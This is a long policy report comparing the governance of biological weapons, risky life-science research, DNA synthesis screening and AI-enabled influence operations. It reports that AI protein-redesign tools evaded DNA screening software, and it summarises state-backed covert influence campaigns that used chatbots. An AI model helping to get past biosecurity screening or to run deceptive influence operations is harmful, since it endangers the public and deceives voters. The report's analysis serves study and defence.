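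Inspectors could therefore find a biological programme, but they needed trade records, a defector and access to a defeated country that could not expel them. Inspections were also useful in 2003, when the United States justified its invasion partly by claiming that Iraq had revived the programme. UN inspectors had returned a few months earlier and found no evidence of this. The claim was false, but the inspectors could not stop the United States from invading before they had finished.

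### Declarations and the failed protocol

The parties first tried to repair the convention with a confidence-building measure. Since 1987 they have agreed to report every year on matters such as high-security laboratories, defence programmes, outbreaks of disease and vaccine plants. For most of that time fewer than half sent a report, and the share has only recently risen slightly above half. Nobody checks what the reports say, and the Soviet Union filed them while Biopreparat was still making weapons.

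A support unit at the UN in Geneva collects the declarations and organises meetings. Wasil and colleagues count three full-time staff, and in 2022 the parties agreed to pay for a fourth. The convention's budget, including meetings, has been roughly $2 million a year or less. By comparison, the agency that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has about 500 staff and a budget of around €80 million.

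A more ambitious attempt to strengthen the convention began in 1991, when the parties asked a group of experts known as VEREX to study possible verification measures. The group examined 21 measures and concluded that some could be useful in combination. Governments then spent six years negotiating a binding protocol. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare the facilities most relevant to the convention. A new organisation would have visited some of these facilities at random and investigated suspected breaches.

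The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. Ambassador Donald Mahley argued that it would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". A government could, for example, put its weapons work in a small pharmaceutical plant that it didn't have to declare. Wasil and colleagues add that the United States worried that visitors to American companies might learn their trade secrets. Officials also wanted to protect the country's defensive research.

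Some of that research was hard to reconcile with the convention. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had commissioned tests of a model of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax Russian scientists had made, to see whether the American vaccine worked against it. The government described both projects as defensive, but critics pointed out that Article I has no explicit exception for building delivery devices. If Russia had done the same work in secret, American officials would probably have suspected it of violating the convention.

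The American objections that the inspections were too weak and too intrusive can both be true, because a cheat can move to an undeclared site while an honest company has to admit inspectors. But Mahley was asking a great deal of the protocol. Inspections don't have to catch every violator to be worth having, and a programme with 50,000 employees would have been much harder to hide from them than a single small plant. They might have forced a cheating government to work on a smaller scale or give up some of its best facilities. However, clean inspection reports could also have made other governments too trusting.

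### The working group and the AI proposal

The parties did not formally return to verification until December 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports on the talks, negotiators had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the group's draft report by the end of August 2026. They had five working days left, 7–11 December. The group decides by consensus, and its members have accepted each paragraph on the understanding that it lapses if they can't agree on the whole document.

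Some of the oldest disputes remain unresolved. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies export controls as one of them. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful use, while others insist on their right to refuse a sale that might contribute to a weapon. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. In August the United States also questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification and opposed language that would let donors outside the convention, such as the European Union, contribute to a cooperation fund.

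The group had already missed a deadline in December 2025. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that the parties' annual meeting, held afterwards, opened and closed on the same day because of Russian procedural objections.

Even if the group reaches agreement this December, the convention will still have no inspectors. The draft would create one body to advise on science and another to coordinate assistance between countries. It would also enlarge the support unit, though CBW Events (2026) reported in February that the negotiators had left the number of new staff blank. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) describes a plan to assign verification to another working group, which would develop measures that might or might not be binding. A review conference in 2027 would consider the results. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian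 ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding".

President Donald Trump raised hopes of faster progress in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". American governments had resisted binding verification since 2001, so Fluegel saw a political opening, and noted that Russia quickly called the idea "brilliant". A month later the United States (2025) described a broader "suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcement, verification and implementation.

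Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno gave more detail in Geneva that December. He suggested that AI could help governments complete their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Trench, a disarmament blog that had doubted the proposal from the start, complained that he mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it to AI. The United States submitted no working paper on the subject to that month's session. The doubts it raised in August 2026 about binding verification suggest that its negotiating position has changed less than Trump's speech implied.

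AI could still help with part of verification. Software that compared customs records with the output of declared vaccine plants might have flagged Iraq's 39 tonnes of growth medium years before inspectors found it. But the convention doesn't oblige states to hand over those records, and someone would still have needed the right to visit Iraq's laboratories and ask where the material had gone. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* makes the more general point that AI can help the parties collect and compare information but can't create a verification regime they haven't agreed to.

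### What inspectors achieved with chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also makes legality depend on purpose, but it adds lists of chemicals that states must declare and an inspection agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Wasil and colleagues explain that the OPCW carries out routine inspections and can send a team to a suspected site within 12 hours of giving notice. The country concerned can't refuse such a "challenge inspection", which only a three-quarters vote of the agency's 41-member council can stop. No government is known to have requested one, perhaps because an accuser would be embarrassed if the team found nothing.

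The inspectors' greatest success was verifying the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, which ended in July 2023 when the United States destroyed the last of its stock. No international agency verified the destruction of the Soviet biological arsenal, which helps explain why doubts about Russia persist.

Syria shows what inspectors can do when a government cheats. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which international teams had removed by mid-2014. But the government had kept some weapons, and its forces went on using sarin and chlorine. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed them for a sarin attack in April 2017, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of the investigation's mandate.

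In 2018, OPCW members bypassed Russia's Security Council veto by voting, by a large majority, to let the agency identify attackers itself. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention could not have done this by majority vote, because their practice is to decide by consensus. The agency's investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. None of this brought the perpetrators to trial, and Russia continued to protect Syria in the Security Council.

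Inspectors could reach the remaining weapons only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* of October 2026, the British foreign ministry (FCDO) welcomed the destruction of 42 munitions that August and the return of Syria's rights. Inspection had removed most of the arsenal within a year and produced an authoritative record of who used the rest, but Syria cooperated fully only after its government changed.

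Russia presents a similar problem. Britain accuses it of using the nerve agent Novichok in England in 2018 and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, and of systematically using toxic chemicals in Ukraine. Russia denies this. OPCW laboratories confirmed the nerve agent in both poisonings, and the OPCW has found riot control agents, which armies may not use as weapons, in munitions that Ukraine recovered from the front. Governments have responded with sanctions, and Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's council, but Britain says the violations are continuing.

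Wasil and colleagues conclude from cases like these that any international agreement on AI will probably need effective verification. The chemical record supports them on disarmament, since other states would not have trusted a government's word alone that it had destroyed its stockpiles. It gives less support to the idea that inspections prevent use. Several armies have used chemical weapons since 1997 despite the risk of inspection, whereas no state has been firmly shown to have used biological weapons in war since 1975. The weapons themselves probably explain much of the difference. Chlorine, for example, is a common industrial chemical that a helicopter crew can drop on a town, and it takes effect immediately.

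Inspection would also achieve less against biological weapons than against chemical ones. A chemical arsenal large enough for war weighs many tonnes and takes years to destroy. A government that expected inspectors could sterilise its tanks, keep a few vials of bacteria and start again after the inspectors left.

### Why states have rarely used biological weapons

CBW Events credits the convention with a major part in preventing the spread of biological weapons that many commentators had feared. The Soviet Union and Iraq hid their programmes and lied about them, and no government today claims a right to have such weapons. This gives that view some support, since by Finnemore and Sikkink's test it points to a norm against having them. But a government might also hide its weapons to surprise an enemy or avoid sanctions.

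The alternative explanation is that biological weapons aren't very useful in war. Infected soldiers can keep fighting for days before they fall ill. Wind can carry an agent the wrong way, sunlight kills many microbes, and a contagious disease may spread to the attacker's own side. When Japan spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, it killed many thousands of people but reportedly also made large numbers of its own troops ill. Nixon could give up the American programme with little loss of security because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

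Lena Trabucco argues in an essay for the Hoover Institution that efforts to ban a weapon usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. On that view, the bans on biological weapons and on nuclear weapons in orbit have lasted for much the same reason, which is that most states hardly wanted these weapons.

Low military value can't fully explain why neither the Soviet Union nor Iraq is known to have used its biological weapons in war. The Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear warheads when it built Biopreparat, and it kept the programme going for almost two decades, so some of its leaders must have valued the weapons highly. Iraq had used chemical weapons freely against Iran and its own Kurdish population, but it used neither chemical nor biological weapons against the American-led coalition in 1991, after Washington had threatened severe retaliation. Fear of that retaliation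 explains Iraq's restraint at least as well as a taboo on using disease as a weapon does.

The evidence best supports a modest view of the taboo's effect. The norm has made open possession unacceptable and has probably made using biological weapons more politically damaging, but it did not stop two governments from building them in secret. The weapons' low military value made the norm easier to keep, and the stigma gave governments another reason to forgo weapons of doubtful use. Historians can't cleanly separate the effects of low military value and stigma because both have been present since 1975.

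The difference would matter if the weapons improved. An agent that acted quickly and could not spread beyond its target would remove much of the military reason for restraint, so restraint would depend more on the taboo. In August 2026 Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, who chairs the working group, told delegates about recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not seen before in nature. That work makes the past half-century a less reliable guide to the future, although it does not in itself produce a usable weapon.

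The taboo restrains individuals and terrorist groups even less. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s and failed for technical reasons, then killed people with sarin. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. The convention applies to such people only indirectly, by requiring each state to prohibit biological weapons within its territory. Protection against such attacks therefore depends largely on how governments and laboratories control dangerous research.

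## Risk review in biological research

The ban on biological weapons leaves each state to control what its own laboratories do. The United States does much of this through risk review, in which researchers describe a planned experiment to a committee that decides whether they may go ahead and with what precautions. The practice began as a voluntary agreement among scientists and became a condition of public funding, so it is the closest precedent for requiring AI developers to assess their models.

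### From a voluntary pause to a funding rule

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. No laboratory is known to have defied the request, although nobody could enforce it.

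The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. For riskier experiments, researchers would use better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. They advised against a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The meeting dealt with accidents, and the organisers deliberately kept biological weapons off the agenda.

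The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. NIH had no general power to regulate laboratories, but it could withhold grants. Congress considered a law covering all laboratories but never passed one. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT in 1976, and the next year it passed an ordinance making the guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, including private ones. Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology, so the ordinance evidently didn't drive the industry away.

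From the late 1970s, NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages as experiments suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. This made the rules easier to follow and probably helped them last. But there may have been few disasters to prevent, so the absence of one is weak evidence of how well review worked.

### What a biosafety committee decides

The guidelines require each institution to have a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of whom must have no other connection with the institution. A researcher who wants to modify a virus, for example, sends the committee a description of the genes, their source, the organism that will receive them and the proposed containment. The committee checks the laboratory, the training of its staff and the researcher's estimate of the risk.

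Many routine experiments are exempt, and others can begin as soon as the researcher notifies the committee. Work with most human pathogens needs the committee's approval first. A few experiments, such as giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors use against it, also need NIH's approval. The committee can demand stricter containment or refuse permission. If researchers ignore the committee, NIH can suspend their grants or require prior approval for every such project at the institution.

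In 1981, NIH took several grants away from Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, because he had tried to treat two patients, one in Italy and one in Israel, with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. NIH could penalize him for work done abroad because he depended on American funding.

Risk review is much less extensive where no federal money is involved. A university that receives NIH support for recombinant DNA research must apply the NIH guidelines to all such research, including privately funded projects. A company with no NIH money can ignore them, although many have set up review committees voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that no overarching federal law governs laboratory safety. The partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which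 requires any laboratory, public or private, to register before holding certain dangerous pathogens and toxins.

The guidelines also leave out unmodified pathogens. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy on all biohazards, including natural microbes that cause human disease. Under NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the policy would apply to every relevant project at an institution with any NIH funding. Institutions would give a written assurance of compliance every four years instead of updating their committee's registration annually, according to NIH's comparison of the two sets of rules (2026). The comment period closed on 19 October.

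### Research that could start a pandemic

Biosafety committees judge whether a laboratory can do an experiment safely. They were not designed to decide whether anyone should do it, or whether publishing the result would help a terrorist. That became a serious problem in 2011, when Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both with NIH funding, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

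A US government advisory board learned of the results only after the scientists had submitted them to journals. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals leave out the methods. The following month 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such work, which they extended to about a year. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, though it split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's. The journals published both papers in full. The Dutch government had also required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper abroad.

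The pause gave governments time to write rules, but it came after the riskiest experiments. NIH's leaders had defended the work in a newspaper article in December 2011, before either paper was published. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and fierce critic of this research, complains in *The Fauci factor* that nobody had weighed its risks against its benefits beforehand. His essay is partisan, but the conflict of interest it describes is real, because NIH was judging the danger of projects it had chosen to fund.

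A US policy of March 2012 required federal agencies to review seven kinds of experiment with 15 pathogens and toxins, and a policy of September 2014 gave universities a similar duty. In the summer of 2014, several accidents at government laboratories, including possible exposure of staff to live anthrax, raised doubts about safety at even the best facilities. In October the White House stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" research that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and NIH later exempted about half of them.

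The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a review of research likely to create a potential pandemic pathogen. Experts outside the funding agency would weigh the benefits, the risks and any safer way to answer the same question. They saw only projects the agency referred to them and had reviewed just a handful by early 2023.

An NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation, shows why referrals mattered. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for work on bat coronaviruses. NIH staff decided that the work didn't need the special review, but told EcoHealth to report at once if a modified virus grew much faster than the original. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. In January 2025 the health department barred EcoHealth from federal funding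 for five years. This severe penalty came years after the experiment, and NIH had relied on EcoHealth to report any problems itself.

A broader policy issued in May 2024 took effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to replace it and to suspend funding for potentially dangerous work in the meantime. The order also directed agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign institutions in countries such as China, according to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research Trump EO Tracker*.

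The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026 and bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The term covers work with any biological agent if the work could seriously harm society and is meant or substantially likely to have one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment.

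Researchers must declare in writing whether a proposal might meet this definition. If it might, they and a review group at their institution assess the risks and benefits and explain how they will change the experiment to avoid a prohibited outcome. The funding agency passes the assessment to a single independent body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days. That body can also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers found no danger. A researcher who unexpectedly gets a prohibited result must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

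Earlier policies let reviewers approve dangerous work if its benefits justified the risk. The new policy largely removes that choice, so it is closer to restricting research at the source than to requiring risk assessment. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the policy's vague wording will cause confusion. The American Society for Microbiology warns that the policy could weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*.

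Privately funded work remains the main gap in oversight. Institutions that take federal money must report such research every year, but the government has only "strongly encouraged" others to adopt similar oversight. The U.S. government acknowledges that stopping all of it would require legislation. The policy generally does not cover designing new biological agents on a computer, but it applies once researchers propose to make one.

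NIH announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until the review body and detailed guidance were in place. These were due in mid-October and mid-November, and it isn't clear that agencies met either deadline.

### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to protect them from HIV. Scientists widely agreed that the technique was not safe enough for use in pregnancy, and Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited it but specified no penalty. Investigators in Guangdong province found that He had raised the money himself, avoided supervision and forged an ethics approval, so his work was not subject to the two usual checks, a funder's conditions and review by an ethics committee.

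Several American scientists had known of his plans or of the pregnancy. Some advised him against it, but none warned the public. Once the news was out, more than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned him and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine without a licence.

China then wrote the norm into law. Since March 2021, implanting an edited human embryo has been a crime with a sentence of up to seven years. The World Health Organization recommended a confidential way to report such experiments, which might have helped the scientists who had doubts about He's work. No further birth from an edited embryo has been publicly confirmed since the third child in He's project was born. The scandal strengthened the norm, but professional disapproval alone had not stopped He, who was determined and had his own money.

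### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A supplier can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is before shipping anything that matches. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Private developers produced screening software in the mid-2000s, and in 2009 several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium with a common screening standard.

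The US government followed with voluntary guidance in 2010. It covered double-stranded DNA of at least 200 base pairs, the paired units of the genetic code, as The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* explains. By 2023 the guidance was out of date, partly because laboratories could convert RNA into DNA and buy benchtop machines to make their own DNA. The Federal Register (2023) cites both as reasons for a revision.

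The consortium has long estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. That figure overstates the protection, because a malicious buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a goal of having more than 80% of companies screen both orders and customers by 2030. Suppliers that screen can still miss dangerous orders. In a 2023 test approved by the FBI, MIT researchers placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 flu virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them.

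Companies that screen orders also lose business to those that don't. Jason Gammack, who heads a synthesis company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away. He wants Congress to make it compulsory. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined biosecurity experts in asking for the same. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* also calls for records of orders, so that investigators could trace a threat that no single order had revealed.

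In April 2024, the US government had already told researchers who received federal funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screened orders, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The requirement was due to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days after that date, Trump's order required agencies to revise or replace the framework, and the new policy took 18 months to appear.

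The White House issued that policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that it will take full effect in October 2027. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will then have to use certified suppliers, which must check customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA or RNA. The government's standards agency, NIST, will test the screening software instead of accepting suppliers' own assurances. New benchtop machines must block jobs that approved software hasn't cleared.

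Kevin Esvelt of MIT and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University welcome screening but see large gaps in the new US rules on synthetic DNA. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, quotes Esvelt's concern that the rules cover only federally funded researchers. Gronvall points out that they don't cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that biologists can modify dangerous organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work.

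A Senate bill would require DNA suppliers to screen orders regardless of who pays for them. It dates from January 2026, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, and Congress has not passed it. American law would still not cover foreign suppliers that don't sell to the United States. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which argues that screening belongs in US-China talks on AI. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could spread without an agreement, because foreign companies would adopt them to keep American customers.

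AI has also made screening harder. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that screening software missed some of the corresponding DNA orders. The team told the software's developers before publishing and restricted access to the most sensitive details. Updates to the software then caught most of the redesigned proteins, though not all. The researchers did not make the proteins, so they did not establish how many would have been harmful. Requiring suppliers to screen is therefore not enough unless someone keeps testing and updating the software, a job the new policy gives to NIST.

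### Why researchers accepted review

NIH describes itself as the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, and few American universities could do without its money, so it could change the rules for thousands of laboratories by changing the terms of its grants. For laboratories that NIH doesn't fund, governments have had to legislate, as Cambridge and China did, or rely on goodwill.

Laboratories are also fairly easy to find, because they have addresses, trained staff and suppliers, and the most dangerous work needs specially built rooms. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, finds that effective governance tends to concentrate on physical assets such as laboratories, because information is much harder to control. The spread of benchtop DNA synthesis machines weakens this advantage by moving synthesis out of a small number of companies.

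Researchers had their own reasons to cooperate. In the 1970s they feared that Congress or city councils would otherwise impose harsher rules, and in 2012 flu researchers used their pause partly to explain their work to a worried public. Concern for public trust best encouraged cooperation when scientists could also expect to resume most of their research. They cannot expect to resume the work that the 2026 funding ban prohibits, so compliance will depend more on audits and penalties.

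Vermeer suggests that the model used for genetic engineering might suit AI that is easy to obtain but could do great harm. However, private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI development, so no public funder has the influence over AI companies that NIH has over universities. A government that wanted the same influence would have to get it another way, for example through its own purchases of AI or by passing a law.

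## Limits on the use of AI in influence operations

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to change what a population believes or does, for political or strategic ends. Governments ran such operations long before AI, but a chatbot can now cheaply write the posts, translate them and answer replies under a false name. Because ordinary businesses use the same chatbots, most proposals would limit this use instead of the technology. No treaty does that yet. The nearest equivalents are AI companies' own usage rules, a voluntary accord that technology companies signed in 2024, and labelling laws in the European Union and China.

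### What a limit could forbid

Suppose a Russian contractor wants to turn Argentines against Ukraine. He has a chatbot write articles, invents journalists to sign them, releases the worst articles just before an election and hides that Moscow is paying. A rule could forbid any of these steps, and who has to obey it depends on which step it forbids.

| What the rule forbids | Who must obey it | What it misses |
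|---|---|---|
| Generating deceptive content | AI companies and their users | Text that becomes deceptive only when someone posts it under a false name |
| Running false accounts | Social media platforms and their users | Articles that invented journalists place in real news outlets |
| Deceiving voters before an election | Campaigns, advertisers and platforms | Operations about wars or foreign policy |
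| Concealing a state's role | Governments and their contractors | Deception by private groups and domestic campaigns |

A ban on concealment would interfere least with speech. A government could still use as much AI as it liked to argue its case abroad, provided it identified itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) draws a similar line, defining covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics by people who hide their identity or intentions. But a ban that applied to everyone would also take anonymity away from dissidents. To protect them, it would have to bind only governments and the people they pay, and other states would then have to prove who had paid.

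International law already forbids a state to intervene in another's internal affairs, but only if it uses coercion. The International Court of Justice called coercion the essence of unlawful intervention in its 1986 ruling on American support for rebels in Nicaragua. The United States and Britain have both said that hacking an election to change the result would be unlawful. A foreign government's lies to voters are much harder to call coercion, because voters still choose for themselves. A false message about the date of the vote comes closer, since it could stop people from voting. The UN's cyber norms help little here, because they protect voting systems from damage but don't cover what voters read.

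A 1936 convention on broadcasting set a stricter rule. It required its parties to stop broadcasts likely to harm international understanding through statements the broadcasters knew, or should have known, were false. The United States never joined, and Britain and France later withdrew. Western governments have generally resisted bans on false information because authoritarian governments could use such bans to silence criticism from abroad.

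### How AI companies enforce their rules

The large AI companies forbid covert influence operations in their terms of use. They can enforce this on their own services because every request passes through their servers. Software flags suspicious accounts, then investigators compare what an account generated with what has appeared online.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a typical case. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to an account, probably in Russia, used to write articles about African politics. The user usually wrote in English but sometimes pasted in a manager's instructions, which were in Russian. Many of the articles appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in Norwegian academic records, and his photograph matched one on the profile of a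 law student in St Petersburg. OpenAI banned the account and Meta removed the related Facebook pages.

Other companies publish similar findings. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a firm selling influence as a service had used its Claude model to run more than 100 false social media personas, including to decide when each should comment on, like or share a post. Google said it had removed nearly 11,000 YouTube channels and other accounts linked to state propaganda in the second quarter of 2025, most of them Chinese. Microsoft counted more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries creating fake content with AI in July 2025, over twice as many as in July 2024. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks of all kinds, including those of scammers and hackers. These figures can't be added together or compared, because some count networks and others count accounts or pieces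 of content. A rise in any of them could also mean that the company searched more thoroughly.

OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale to judge how far an operation has spread. Ben Nimmo published the scale in 2020, before he joined the company. A Category 1 operation stays on one platform and within one community. A Category 2 operation reaches either several platforms or several communities, and a Category 3 operation reaches both. An operation enters Category 4 when mainstream media carry its content and Category 5 when politicians or celebrities respond to it or repeat it. A Category 6 operation leads to violence, a change of policy or some other concrete action.

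| Operation and date of report | Apparent origin | Category |
|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs", June 2026 | China | 1 |
| "Fish Food", February 2026 | Russia | Top of 3 |
| "No Bell" (the Godsin articles), February 2026 | Russia | Low 4 |
| "Trolling Stone", February 2026 | Several countries, partly for hire | Low 4 |
| "Bogus Bylines", October 2026 | Iran | 4 |
| "Dark Clark", October 2026 | Russia | 5 |

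Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the five operations OpenAI exposed in May 2024 scored above 2. The higher grades since then don't prove that AI has made operations more effective, because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and a few articles in regional newspapers are enough for Category 4. Trolling Stone, which defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, got that grade even though its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. The scale also measures how far a message travelled, not whether anyone believed it.

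Dark Clark is the strongest case so far. Its Russian operators invented a woman called Mia Clark and used her to run a think-tank, the Social Research Center, whose staff in Latin America apparently didn't know whom they worked for. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* reports that the operators also posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events honouring Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as Nazi. Articles about the events then appeared in Peru and Poland, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group spread a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI* reports that the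 government had to deny the claim.

AI played a modest part in this operation. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports. Unwitting employees produced most of the think-tank's original work. A perfectly enforced ban on AI would therefore have made the operation slower and more expensive but probably would not have prevented it. The greater benefit of OpenAI's rules was that enforcing them exposed the whole scheme.

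Fish Food also suggests that distribution matters more than writing. One of its users had ChatGPT produce seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most popular got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. Platforms that remove large false accounts may therefore do more to limit an operation than AI companies that refuse to write for it.

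### What the reports cannot see

In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

The user's other reports described a much larger effort that Chinese police called "cyber special operations". It had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of false accounts, and it ran Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers. OpenAI could see this work only because the user also used ChatGPT for his paperwork. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, and writing comments that praise Beijing doesn't require the best model.

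The campaign seems to have failed. OpenAI found videos with single-digit view counts, and the campaign's most popular cartoon on one art site had 108 views. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

Even on its own servers, a company often sees only a small part of an operation. In August 2026 OpenAI exposed Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that ChatGPT wrote posts advertising the institute's website but none of the site's content. Bans also don't always last. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian group that the company exposed in 2024 and that returned the next year, using other companies' tools to make videos.

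Investigators learn a good deal from operators' reports to their superiors, but these reports are unreliable. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* notes that the people behind Dark Clark asked ChatGPT to find incidents in Latin America that they could take credit for. Investigators also cannot always tell who gave the orders. Bogus Bylines placed almost 100 articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* reports that OpenAI could not connect the operators to the Iranian government and thought they looked like a commercial firm working for a client. A norm that bound only governments would be hard to apply to such a case.

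### The Munich accord

Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared online in which the leader of a pro-European party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. He lost to a candidate friendlier to Russia. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) note in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* that the recording's effect on the result is still disputed and that nobody has firmly established a Russian role. The case nevertheless persuaded many people that AI could disrupt the elections due in dozens of countries in 2024.

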